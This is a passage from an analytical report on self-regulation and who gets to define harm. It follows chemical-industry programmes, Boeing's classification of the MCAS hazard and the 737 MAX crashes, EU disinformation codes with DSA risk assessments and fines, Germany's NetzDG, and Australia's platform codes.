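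Dirtier companies were more likely to join, so a simple comparison of members and non-members can mistake that difference for an effect of the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the two using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are factors assumed to make a parent company more likely to join without otherwise affecting pollution at its plants. If plants whose parents joined because of these factors still pollute more, the programme is a more likely cause than the kind of company. The method is reliable only if that assumption holds. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) count this study, like King and Lenox's, among those that found voluntary programmes to be counter-productive.

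### What the planning laws had that Responsible Care lacked

Companies set their own goals under both systems, so that can't explain why only one seems to have worked. The most important difference is probably that Massachusetts law requires every large user of listed chemicals to write a plan, so a poor performer gets no special credit for having one. A chemical company could join Responsible Care, benefit from the program's reputation and do very little.

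In Massachusetts, a planner must also certify the plan, whereas members of Responsible Care graded themselves. Planners do little to make companies set ambitious goals, and TURI's *Toxics Use Reduction Planners* notes that some have a background in plant operations, so they may not be very independent. But they make it harder to file a plan with no analysis behind it.

Public data alone can't explain the difference, because members of Responsible Care reported to the same federal inventory as everyone else. The association didn't tie its codes to any level of reported releases. King and Lenox think self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", and they point to the American nuclear industry, whose own safety body inspects power stations. That body has twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

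Researchers haven't tested which feature matters most. Bennear's figure is an average over 14 states and measures pounds of chemicals, while King and Lenox measure toxicity. However, Bui and Kapon find that filing fees and non-reporting penalties affected plants' releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor, which suggests that duties work better when someone can check the numbers.

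When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's findings, the chemical industry replied that it had already replaced the old codes. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of accidents at chemical plants, the industry's association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, changed Responsible Care in April 2003 to require management systems certified by outsiders, and the requirement took effect for all participants in 2005. Both pollution studies use data from before that change, when companies checked themselves.

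### What the inventory can miss

The government chose the chemicals and the reporting rules, but the companies supply the numbers. A plant can report a lower figure because it polluted less or because it estimated differently. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper from Brandeis University, closer monitoring could push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Part of any measured improvement may therefore come from a change in reporting.

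The reporting thresholds create another gap. A plant that uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent has to report its releases, but it can stop if it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds. Its reported releases of that solvent then drop to zero, even though its pollution has barely changed.

Counting pounds can also reward a plant for switching to a more toxic chemical. If a plant stops releasing 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol and starts releasing ten pounds of something as toxic as arsenic, its releases fall by 99.8% in pounds but rise tenfold on King and Lenox's toxicity scale. If the new chemical isn't on the government's list, the inventory records only the drop in isopropyl alcohol.

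## Boeing and the classification of aircraft hazards

American aircraft makers have less freedom than banks or chemical plants, at least on paper. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets how often a dangerous failure may happen, and the manufacturer can't change that limit, whereas an AI developer usually chooses both its test and its threshold. But the aircraft manufacturer rates how dangerous each failure would be, and that rating determines which limit applies. Rating a failure two classes lower allows it to happen 10,000 times as often.

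### One in a billion

Engineers put each possible failure on an airliner into one of four classes, based on what it would do to the aircraft and the people aboard. A failure that would kill many people, usually by destroying the aircraft, is catastrophic. FAA regulations require such a failure to be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. The table shows what each limit would allow in an imaginary fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

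| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Failures allowed in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 a year |
| Major | Less control or noticeably more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 30 a year |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 1 every 3 years |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 1 every 330 years |

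European regulators' guidance explains the limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours for each possible catastrophic failure. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of that rate. The 100 was a guess, but every manufacturer has to work to the same limit.

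Nobody can test a system for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so manufacturers calculate the probability of failure from the failure rates of the parts. If a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours, one sensor is enough when the resulting failure is classed as major. When the failure is classed as catastrophic, that rate is 10,000 times too high, so the aircraft needs a second sensor. If the system acts only when two independent sensors agree, the chance that both are wrong in the same hour is one in 10 billion, which is within the catastrophic limit.

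### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

Federal law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private people. At Boeing, a unit of company employees checks designs against FAA rules and approves many of them on the agency's behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, counted about 1,500 people in this unit and 45 in the FAA office that oversaw it, of whom 24 were engineers. At the start of the 737 MAX project, the FAA let the unit accept about 40% of the certification plans, and later more. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on the aircraft's new flight-control software, but later delegated that as well.

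Delegation is common around the world, and the system that relied on it had a very good safety record. In October 2019 the review's chair, Christopher Hart, put the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and noted that one passenger had died on US airlines in more than ten years. This record is weak evidence for delegation, because it also reflects pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control.

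In a 2016 Boeing survey of its employees who represented the FAA, 39% of those who answered perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. These figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

### How Boeing classified MCAS

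The MAX was an update of a 1960s design, with larger engines that tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the fuselage showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

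Boeing had a financial reason to play down the MCAS software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. That could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million. In June 2013, Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because if they emphasized that it was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to the plan, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that this person told the agency.

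Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed Boeing's reasoning. Boeing argued that pilots would notice the nose dropping or the trim wheel turning, and could hold the aircraft level with the ordinary controls. If the stabilizer kept moving, they would recognize a "runaway stabilizer", a fault they train for, and switch off the stabilizer's motor.

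Boeing tested an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the broken sensor that might have set MCAS off. A false sensor reading also shakes the captain's control column and triggers warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The test pilots therefore faced one problem with an obvious cause instead of the several problems a real crew would face at once.

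Boeing's classification depended on an assumed reaction time from FAA guidance, which allows pilots one second to recognize a fault and three seconds to react. The guidance tells test pilots how long to wait before they respond, but manufacturers seem to have used it to predict what airline pilots would do. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies behind the figure, which goes back to at least 1968. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected, so the FAA's figure was too optimistic.

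Boeing also had evidence that four seconds was too short. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots, working with a colleague, responded in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked whether Boeing should raise the classification, on the assumption that some pilots would be too slow. The slow response appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of the employees who represented the FAA knew about it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that anyone told the agency. Boeing replied that the rules did not require it to share those documents.

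### The 2016 change

MCAS could originally move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and only at high speed. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing let MCAS work at low speeds too and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees.

This made the pilot's reaction time matter much more. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, or just over one degree in four seconds. Under the 0.6-degree limit, a pilot who took ten seconds to react would have had the same movement to undo as one who took four. Under the new 2.5-degree limit, the slower pilot would have had to undo the full 2.5 degrees, more than twice as much as the faster one.

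Boeing had pilots try the stronger version of MCAS in a simulator and kept the same hazard classification. But it did not update the written safety analysis, because it had already analyzed high-speed flight, which it considered the critical case. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented analysis of failures in the later versions of the software. Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

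In December 2015, a Boeing engineer who also represented the FAA asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS kept undoing the pilot's adjustments, an engineer asked again about faulty readings, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Those at a meeting a week later concluded that the design did not need to change. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, later told the committee that he had approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

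### Why one sensor was enough

FAA guidance says that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. The rules still allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor because Boeing had not rated that sensor's failure as catastrophic. An earlier Boeing analysis had found that the aircraft would be in catastrophic danger if one sensor stopped working while the other gave a false reading. Boeing treated this as the worst case and did not separately examine a single false reading. Once MCAS was added, one false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

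Boeing's choice of assumptions also made the probability limit much easier to meet. Boeing gave an MCAS failure the higher rating of hazardous in some more extreme flight conditions, where the limit is one in 10 million flight hours. It then assumed that the aircraft would be in those conditions for only one hour in 1,000, so MCAS itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit. Boeing took the one-in-1,000 figure from guidance on choosing which flight tests to run, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review said that using it this way was not standard in the industry.

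Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the controls.

### The two crashes

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out what was wrong. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, again after a false sensor reading, and killed all 157 people aboard.

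By a rough calculation, the MAX had catastrophic failures at more than 400 times the rate the FAA allows. Fewer than 400 MAXs were in service when regulators grounded them in March 2019, 22 months after the first passenger flight. Even if all of them had flown 16 hours a day for the whole period, the fleet would have flown about 4.3 million hours, and two planes crashed in that time. Two crashes are a small sample, but bad luck can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

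After the crashes, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the pilots had not responded as the manufacturer and the regulator had expected, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make Boeing and other manufacturers redo any safety assessment that relies on quick and correct action by pilots, this time accounting for every alarm that might sound at once. The FAA said it would review the recommendations while evaluating changes to the MAX, and Boeing said it would work with the FAA on them, according to the Daily Herald.

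### Would the FAA have chosen a different class?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. Its members thought officials who understood the software would have demanded a separate review, because no manufacturer had used the stabilizer in that way before. Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told Congress that MCAS seemed to be a safety-critical system, a label that would have brought closer scrutiny.

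Boeing said it had told the FAA "on numerous occasions" about the expanded MCAS, and that FAA staff had watched it work during test flights. Both claims seem partly true, but the information reached different offices in fragments, and Boeing did not update some of the main certification documents. Boeing also said its experts had considered repeated activation and judged that crews could handle it with familiar techniques.

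The FAA might not have done much better. After the Lion Air crash, the agency's draft review of MCAS found gaps in what Boeing had provided, but no violations of the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also described FAA managers overruling their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for the 787. An official who trusted the four-second figure and saw the same simulator test might well have rated the failure as major too.

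The evidence that Boeing defined harm in its own interest is strongest for the way it described MCAS, since its motive is recorded in the 2013 minutes. The evidence is weaker for the hazard classification, because Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. But Boeing had a result that contradicted those assumptions, and a large financial interest in not acting on it.

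### The 2020 reform

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time the nose rises too high. A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and report later changes to them. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical system, it must check the assumptions about human behaviour on which the system relies. The FAA also approves the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and the law bars their managers from interfering with their work.

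These rules address most of what went wrong with MCAS, but manufacturers still make the first classification. The Act also created a panel of experts, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized its unit to protect these employees better, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff rankings. In August 2024, the FAA revised the regulation on system failures to require explicitly that no single failure cause a catastrophe. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA to act on advice it had received in 2001. The new rule still depends on someone recognizing that a failure would be catastrophic.

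Boeing never lost its general authority to act for the FAA. The agency renewed it for three years in May 2025, so Boeing employees still do this work in 2026. The FAA took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX in 2019 and each new 787 in 2022. It returned part of that job in September 2025, and Boeing and FAA inspectors now issue the certificates in alternate weeks. The inspectors check that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly, so the change gives Boeing no additional say over how to classify a failure.

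## Online platforms in Europe: disinformation and illegal posts

Boeing and the FAA agreed on what a catastrophe was, but European officials who wanted online platforms to act against disinformation had no similar agreement to start from. Most false statements are legal, and people who disagree about politics often disagree about which statements are false.

The EU left much of the problem of disinformation to the platforms, which wrote a code of practice in 2018 and a stricter one in 2022. In 2025 the EU made the second code part of the Digital Services Act (DSA), its main law on online platforms. The DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their own services. Germany's 2017 law instead tied the removal of posts to specific crimes.

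### The first code

The European Commission, the EU's executive, and a group of experts it appointed wrote the definition of disinformation in 2018. It covers "verifiably false or misleading information" spread for profit or to deceive the public that may cause public harm. It excludes satire, honest reporting errors and clearly labelled partisan news. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations adopted this definition in the first Code of Practice on Disinformation that autumn, but chose the commitments themselves. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Online platforms and the advertising industry deliver EU Code of Practice* describes the code as the industry's translation of the official documents into measures it could take.

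The definition is hard to apply to a single post because it depends on intent. Suppose a website invents a story that phone masts spread a virus, to earn advertising money, and a worried parent believes it and shares it word for word. Only the website is spreading disinformation, but a moderator sees the same text in both posts. Platforms therefore work from their own rules on false content. EDMO's *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), from an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, compares those rules with EU texts and national laws, and finds that the dominant EU definitions all require intent and a potential to harm society.

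Three official reviews of the first code were critical. ERGA (2020), the EU's group of national media regulators, monitored how the signatories carried it out. It found that the measures were so general that a company could implement them partially or not at all, and that platforms used different procedures and definitions. TikTok, WhatsApp and Messenger had not signed. ERGA concluded that the EU should move from self-regulation to co-regulation, where the industry's rules have some legal force. The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) drew on ERGA's monitoring, a consultancy's study, a review of the 2019 European elections and the signatories' self-reports. It also found that platforms applied the code inconsistently and incompletely.

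The third review was *Disinformation affecting the EU* (2021), by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's public auditor. It credited the code with getting platforms to give more prominence to authoritative sources early in the COVID-19 pandemic, but found that the code had failed to hold platforms accountable. None of the three reviews could determine how much disinformation the code had prevented, because the platforms had no common way of measuring it.

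### The stronger code and its place in the law

The Commission published guidance in 2021 on what a better code should contain. The signatories "jointly wrote and signed" a new one in June 2022, according to *Discover the Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, a page on the Transparency Centre website, which the signatories run together. The new code had 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Agence Europe reported that the signatories promised, among other things, to cut off advertising revenue from disinformation, label political advertisements, expand fact-checking to every EU language and help outside researchers. Each company chose which commitments to sign up to. Australia's misinformation code, which platforms also wrote, gives signatories a similar choice.

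In October 2024, the signatories asked for the code to become a code of conduct under the DSA. The Commission and a board of national regulators each endorsed the change on February 13, 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*. It took effect on July 1. The code is still voluntary, but it is now a benchmark for judging whether a platform complies with the law, and EUbusiness reported that full adherence may count as an appropriate way to reduce risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar legal role.

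| | 2018 code | 2022 code | 2025 code of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defined disinformation | The Commission and its experts | The Commission, in a 2020 policy paper | Unchanged |
| Who chose the commitments | The industry | The signatories, following Commission guidance | The signatories, who could drop some first |
| Who chose the indicators | Each company for itself | The signatories, after a proposal from EDMO | Mostly unchanged, with a yearly outside audit |

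### A measure the platforms could agree on

The 2022 code provided for "structural indicators", common measures of whether disinformation was rising or falling on each platform. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom (2023), which coordinated EDMO's work on the indicators, reports that EDMO proposed six in September 2022 and that the signatories' working group had failed to agree by December. The data that the platforms offered did not allow a satisfactory comparison between platforms. The group then looked for an outside contractor.

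The contractor, TrustLab, tested two indicators in three countries, and the platforms paid for the work. EDMO had proposed six areas, which the Transparency Centre's *Structural Indicators* lists as prevalence, sources, audience, demonetization, collaboration, and investment in fact-checking and the code itself. The pilot kept prevalence and sources but dropped the other four, including those that would have measured how much money disinformation earned and how much the companies spent on fighting it.

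TrustLab (2023) searched for popular disinformation keywords on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube in Poland, Slovakia and Spain, and found 6,155 posts and 4,460 accounts. Its main measure, "discoverability", was the share of these posts that contained misinformation or disinformation. Twitter, by then renamed X, had the highest share, according to EUbusiness' *Twitter has largest ratio of disinformation posts, says EU* (2023). A reader's note in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023) gives the figure as 42.8%.

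TrustLab looked only at what came up when somebody searched for topics that attract false claims, so the 43% figure does not apply to all posts on X. A platform that puts health authorities at the top of its search results would get a good score even if its recommendation system sent false claims to millions of people who never searched for anything. As EDMO pointed out, TrustLab devised the measure itself, and it had not been part of the original proposal.

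TrustLab (2024) repeated the study with three times as many posts and also recorded any visible action the platforms had taken on them. The platforms ranked in almost the same order each time, which suggests that the differences between them are real. TrustLab found no sign of platform action on 95% of the posts that contained misinformation. The platforms probably did more than this figure suggests, because posts they had already deleted could not appear in the sample, and a platform can show a post to fewer people without labelling it. Even so, it seems unlikely that labels and fact-checks reached most false posts.

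### Dropping commitments and leaving the code

X left the code in May 2023, during the pilot, but TrustLab kept it in the study. When the Commission announced the conversion in 2025, X was the "notable exception" among the major platforms, according to Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part*.

Other companies stayed in the code but promised less. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that it would pull out of the code's fact-checking commitments before they became part of the DSA framework. It argued that adding fact-checks to search results and YouTube videos was not appropriate or effective for its services. Google may have been right about that, but the timing suggests that the commitments' new legal status was part of the reason. Companies have little reason to withdraw a promise they can break without penalty, but the prospect of an audit gives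 them one. Under Braithwaite's proposal for company-written rules, an agency could send weak rules back. The Commission could refuse to endorse the code as a whole, but it could not make Google sign a commitment.

A company that leaves the code is still bound by the DSA, so X must still assess and reduce its risks. Under a recital that guides how the law is interpreted, regulators may take into account an unexplained refusal to join a code. The Commission has not yet fined anyone on that ground.

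### Articles 34 and 35

The DSA applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission enforces them. Under Article 34, these companies must assess their "systemic risks" every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on them. The law lists the risks in four groups:

- the spread of illegal content, including illegal goods;
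- negative effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression;
- "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", and on public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The platform must consider how severe and probable each risk is, but the law contains no scale for either. Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the platform has found. It gives examples, such as changing the recommendation system or how the service displays advertisements, and the platform picks among them.

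Legislators therefore set the list of risks, at least in outline, and left each platform to decide how to measure a risk, what level is too high and whether it has reached that level. The Commission can challenge those decisions later. A bank must hold 8% capital whatever risk its model assigns to a loan, but the law sets no numerical minimum for what a platform must do about a risk. A platform that rates a risk as low therefore has a reason to do less about it.

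None of the four groups mentions disinformation by name. It counts as a risk when it affects, for example, an election or public health. A platform must decide whether a wave of false posts is large enough to have such an effect, which even researchers with good data find difficult to judge.

A platform can describe a danger honestly and still underestimate the remaining risk because it overestimates its own controls. Suppose a marketplace has 100 million listings, of which 1% are illegal. If the company believes its detection system catches 95% of these, it will estimate that 50,000 illegal listings remain. If the system actually catches 60%, 400,000 remain, eight times as many.

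### What the published assessments show

Platforms publish their risk assessments after a delay. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of the three X has published mentions Grok, the AI chatbot built into the service. In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. According to Vergnolle, it generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. In one of its reports, X had rated the spread of such material a "low risk item" because it judged that its controls were managing it.

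X may have written its third report before users began making these images in large numbers, so part of this criticism comes with hindsight. But Grok had been on X since 2023, and Vergnolle argues that X had to assess it because it is either part of X's service or a related system. X also treated the protection of children mainly as a matter of checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform. The law requires platforms to assess risks to children, but X decided which dangers it would look for. This looks like a narrow definition of harm that suited the company.

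The Commission's preliminary view was that Meta's assessment of how many children under 13 use Facebook and Instagram was "incomplete and arbitrary" (quoted in Sarah K, 2026, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate). The Commission considered that Meta had not given enough weight to outside evidence on how many young children use its services and how easily they come to harm.

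The DSA also requires platforms to undergo a yearly audit by an independent firm and publish the results. Since July 2025, the audit has covered the commitments a platform made under the disinformation code, according to ANCOM, the Romanian communications regulator. An auditor can readily check whether a company published a report on time, but it is harder to judge whether the company assessed a risk diligently, because the law sets no figure to audit against. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, which creates the conflict of interest that Coglianese and Lazer warned about.

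### What the Commission has penalised

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. By early December 2026, it had issued three fines under the DSA.

The first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for transparency failures and did not concern X's risk assessment. Among other things, the Commission regarded the blue checkmarks on accounts as a deceptive design that exposed users to scams. *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (Boursorama, 2026) reported that the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026. X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department applied in September to support the company.

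The second fine went to Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, and did concern how the company had assessed its own risk. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that Temu based its 2024 assessment on general information about online shopping, when it should have used evidence about its own site. The Commission had hired an independent testing organisation to buy products on Temu as an ordinary customer would. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and a high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to high safety risks. Customs data also showed high rates of illegal goods in the categories tested. These results show that Temu had seriously underestimated a risk it could have tested for itself, but not how common illegal products are on Temu overall, because the tested categories may be worse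 than the rest of the site.

In July 2026, the European Commission fined AliExpress, another Chinese marketplace, €550 million for both its inadequate risk assessment and its failure to reduce the risk (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to a summary by CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, AliExpress had overestimated how well its system detected and removed illegal products, and had not properly assessed whether it had enough staff to review them. AliExpress called the decision disproportionate and told Jahangir (2026) that it invests substantially in risk assessment.

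Two decisions have rejected a platform's estimate of a risk, but neither rejected its definition of a harm. EU product law determines which chargers and toys are illegal, and a laboratory can test them. The marketplaces only had to estimate how many illegal products they were selling, much as a bank estimates how many of its borrowers will default. The Commission has no comparable test for whether a post is disinformation.

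The Commission also returned part of the measuring to Temu in October 2026, when it accepted the company's action plan. Under the plan, Temu will analyse its own platform's risks and use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu will choose those metrics under much closer supervision than before. It has four months to produce an interim assessment.

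Some harder cases are still undecided. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* gave the preliminary view that TikTok had inadequately assessed how its recommendations draw users into repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image. These videos need not be illegal, so a final decision would have to say how much of this exposure is harmful. On December 3, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* made a similar finding about scam advertisements, which Meta had shown to EU users billions of times. Both companies can respond before the Commission decides.

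The case closest to disinformation has moved more slowly. The Commission began investigating TikTok after the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024, when Romanian authorities reported large disinformation campaigns and the use of bots. Nearly two years later, the Commission was still asking the company for evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

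### Germany's law on named crimes

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which took full effect in January 2018, applied to social networks with more than 2 million registered users in Germany. It listed about 20 existing crimes, including incitement to hatred, threats, defamation and the use of Nazi symbols, and created no new speech offences. When users complained about posts that fell under the listed crimes, networks had 24 hours to remove or block a "manifestly unlawful" post and generally seven days for other unlawful posts. A network whose complaint-handling system failed could be fined up to €50 million.

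A test in early 2017, before Germany passed the law, showed why legislators didn't trust the platforms. The youth protection body jugendschutz.net reported illegal posts to the networks as an ordinary user would. YouTube deleted 90% of them, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. All three companies had rules against hateful posts, and the posts reported to each were illegal in Germany.

Although German law set out a fixed list of offences, the large networks usually checked a reported post against their own community rules first. If the post broke those rules, they deleted it worldwide without considering whether it was illegal in Germany. They reviewed the remaining posts under German law and blocked any criminal ones in Germany only. Most removals were made under the community rules.

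This order made sense because community rules are quicker to apply and moderators don't need legal training to use them. It also didn't let illegal posts through, since a post had to pass both checks to stay up. But a network could remove a legal post at the first step, and readers of its reports couldn't tell how many of the deleted posts had been crimes.

Germany's NetzDG required networks that received more than 100 complaints a year to publish a report every six months. For the first half of 2018, Twitter reported complaints about 264,818 items, YouTube 214,827 and Facebook 1,704. Facebook had far more German users than Twitter but reported less than a hundredth as many items. Twitter and YouTube had built NetzDG complaints into their normal reporting tools, while Facebook counted only complaints made through a separate form that was harder to find.

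In July 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for leaving many complaints about illegal posts out of its public reporting. Users had made these complaints through the ordinary reporting button. The Office said the omission distorted the public's picture of how much illegal content there was and how Facebook dealt with it. Facebook replied that its reporting complied with the law and that the law was unclear. The law specified the crimes and deadlines in detail but left Facebook room to decide what counted as a complaint.

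The reports can't establish whether NetzDG reduced illegal posts, because no comparable figures exist from before 2018. In the first half of 2018, Facebook removed about 21% of the reported items, YouTube 27% and Twitter 11%. These rates don't prove that the decisions were right, but they don't suggest that the networks deleted anything doubtful to avoid fines, which some critics had expected. Germany repealed most of the law in May 2024, when it adapted its own rules to the DSA.

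### Should the state define disinformation?

NetzDG could rely on crimes that parliament had defined and courts had interpreted for decades. Disinformation has no comparable body of law. Legislators could write one, but the usual objection is that governments are poor judges of truth because the disputes are so often about them. Hungary and Russia could both defend their laws against false information as protecting the public. In 2020, Hungary made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to spread falsehoods that obstruct the response to an emergency. In 2022, Russia introduced sentences of up to 15 years for "false information" about its armed forces.

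Even honest officials can be mistaken about which claims are false. In February 2021, after consulting health authorities, Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It reversed the policy in May, when the US government was investigating whether the virus had come from a laboratory. If the original rule had been a law, people might have faced penalties for raising a question that the authorities later took seriously. According to IEU Monitoring, Baudilio Tomé Muguruza, who led the European Court of Auditors' review, made the general point that the EU must avoid infringing freedom of opinion and expression when it fights disinformation.

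This is a good argument against a ministry of truth, but it gives only limited support to letting platforms define harm. A company facing a fine of 6% of its turnover may remove legal posts because it guesses that regulators want them gone. The state then influences what people can say without passing a law that a court could strike down. The DSA tries to limit this by listing harm to freedom of expression among the risks, so platforms are supposed to treat deleting too much as a failure too. Nobody has yet said how to weigh deleting too much against deleting too little.

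Measuring disinformation involves the same difficulty. TrustLab could not calculate its ratio until somebody had decided which of 6,155 posts were false or misleading. Some related problems are easier to check. Investigators in the Romanian case can try to find out whether accounts were bots without deciding whether their posts were true.

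## Australia's industry codes for online platforms

In Europe, the Commission defined disinformation and the platforms chose what to do about it. In Australia, the platforms' trade association also wrote the definition, in a voluntary code that the media regulator could criticise but not change. A separate Australian scheme, for child abuse material and other extreme content, let a different regulator reject the industry's rules and write its own.

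### "Serious and imminent"

In December 2019, the Australian government asked the large platforms to write a code on disinformation. Their association, Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI), published one in February 2021, and eight companies adopted it, including Google, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, monitored the code and reported on it to the government.

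The code applied to false content only if it posed a "serious and imminent" threat of harm. A post telling people to drink bleach to cure COVID-19 would qualify, but a thousand posts over five years claiming that officials rig elections might not, because no single post poses an imminent threat, even though together they could do more damage. The regulator, ACMA, objected in its *Report to government on the adequacy of digital platforms’ disinformation and news quality measures*, delivered in June 2021, that platforms could comply with the code and still ignore slow-building harms, such as declining trust in public institutions.

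When DIGI reviewed the code in 2022, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney made the same complaint and proposed lowering the threshold to "potentially harmful" (UTS, 2022). DIGI made a smaller change in December 2022, when it changed the wording to a "serious and credible" threat, as Gizmodo Australia reported. The law firm Bird & Bird describes the removal of "imminent" as a way to account for chronic harms.

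The industry first set a threshold that the regulator thought too high, then lowered it without being ordered to. Public criticism seems to have changed at least the code's wording. It is unclear whether any platform then acted against more falsehoods, because platforms mostly moderate under their own terms of service. The same UTS submission pointed out that Google had taken action against Sky News videos on YouTube, although the code exempted professional news.

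In 2024, ACMA found "minimal if any improvement" in the quality of the companies' reports on their efforts against misinformation, according to InnovationAus' *Watchdog lashes platforms’ ‘patchy’ misinformation data again*. A bill then before Parliament would have let ACMA demand information from the companies and impose its own standard if the code kept falling short, with large penalties. It also listed the kinds of serious harm that counted, including harm to elections and public health. Opponents said it would chill free speech, and the government dropped the bill in November 2024 because it lacked the votes in the Senate.

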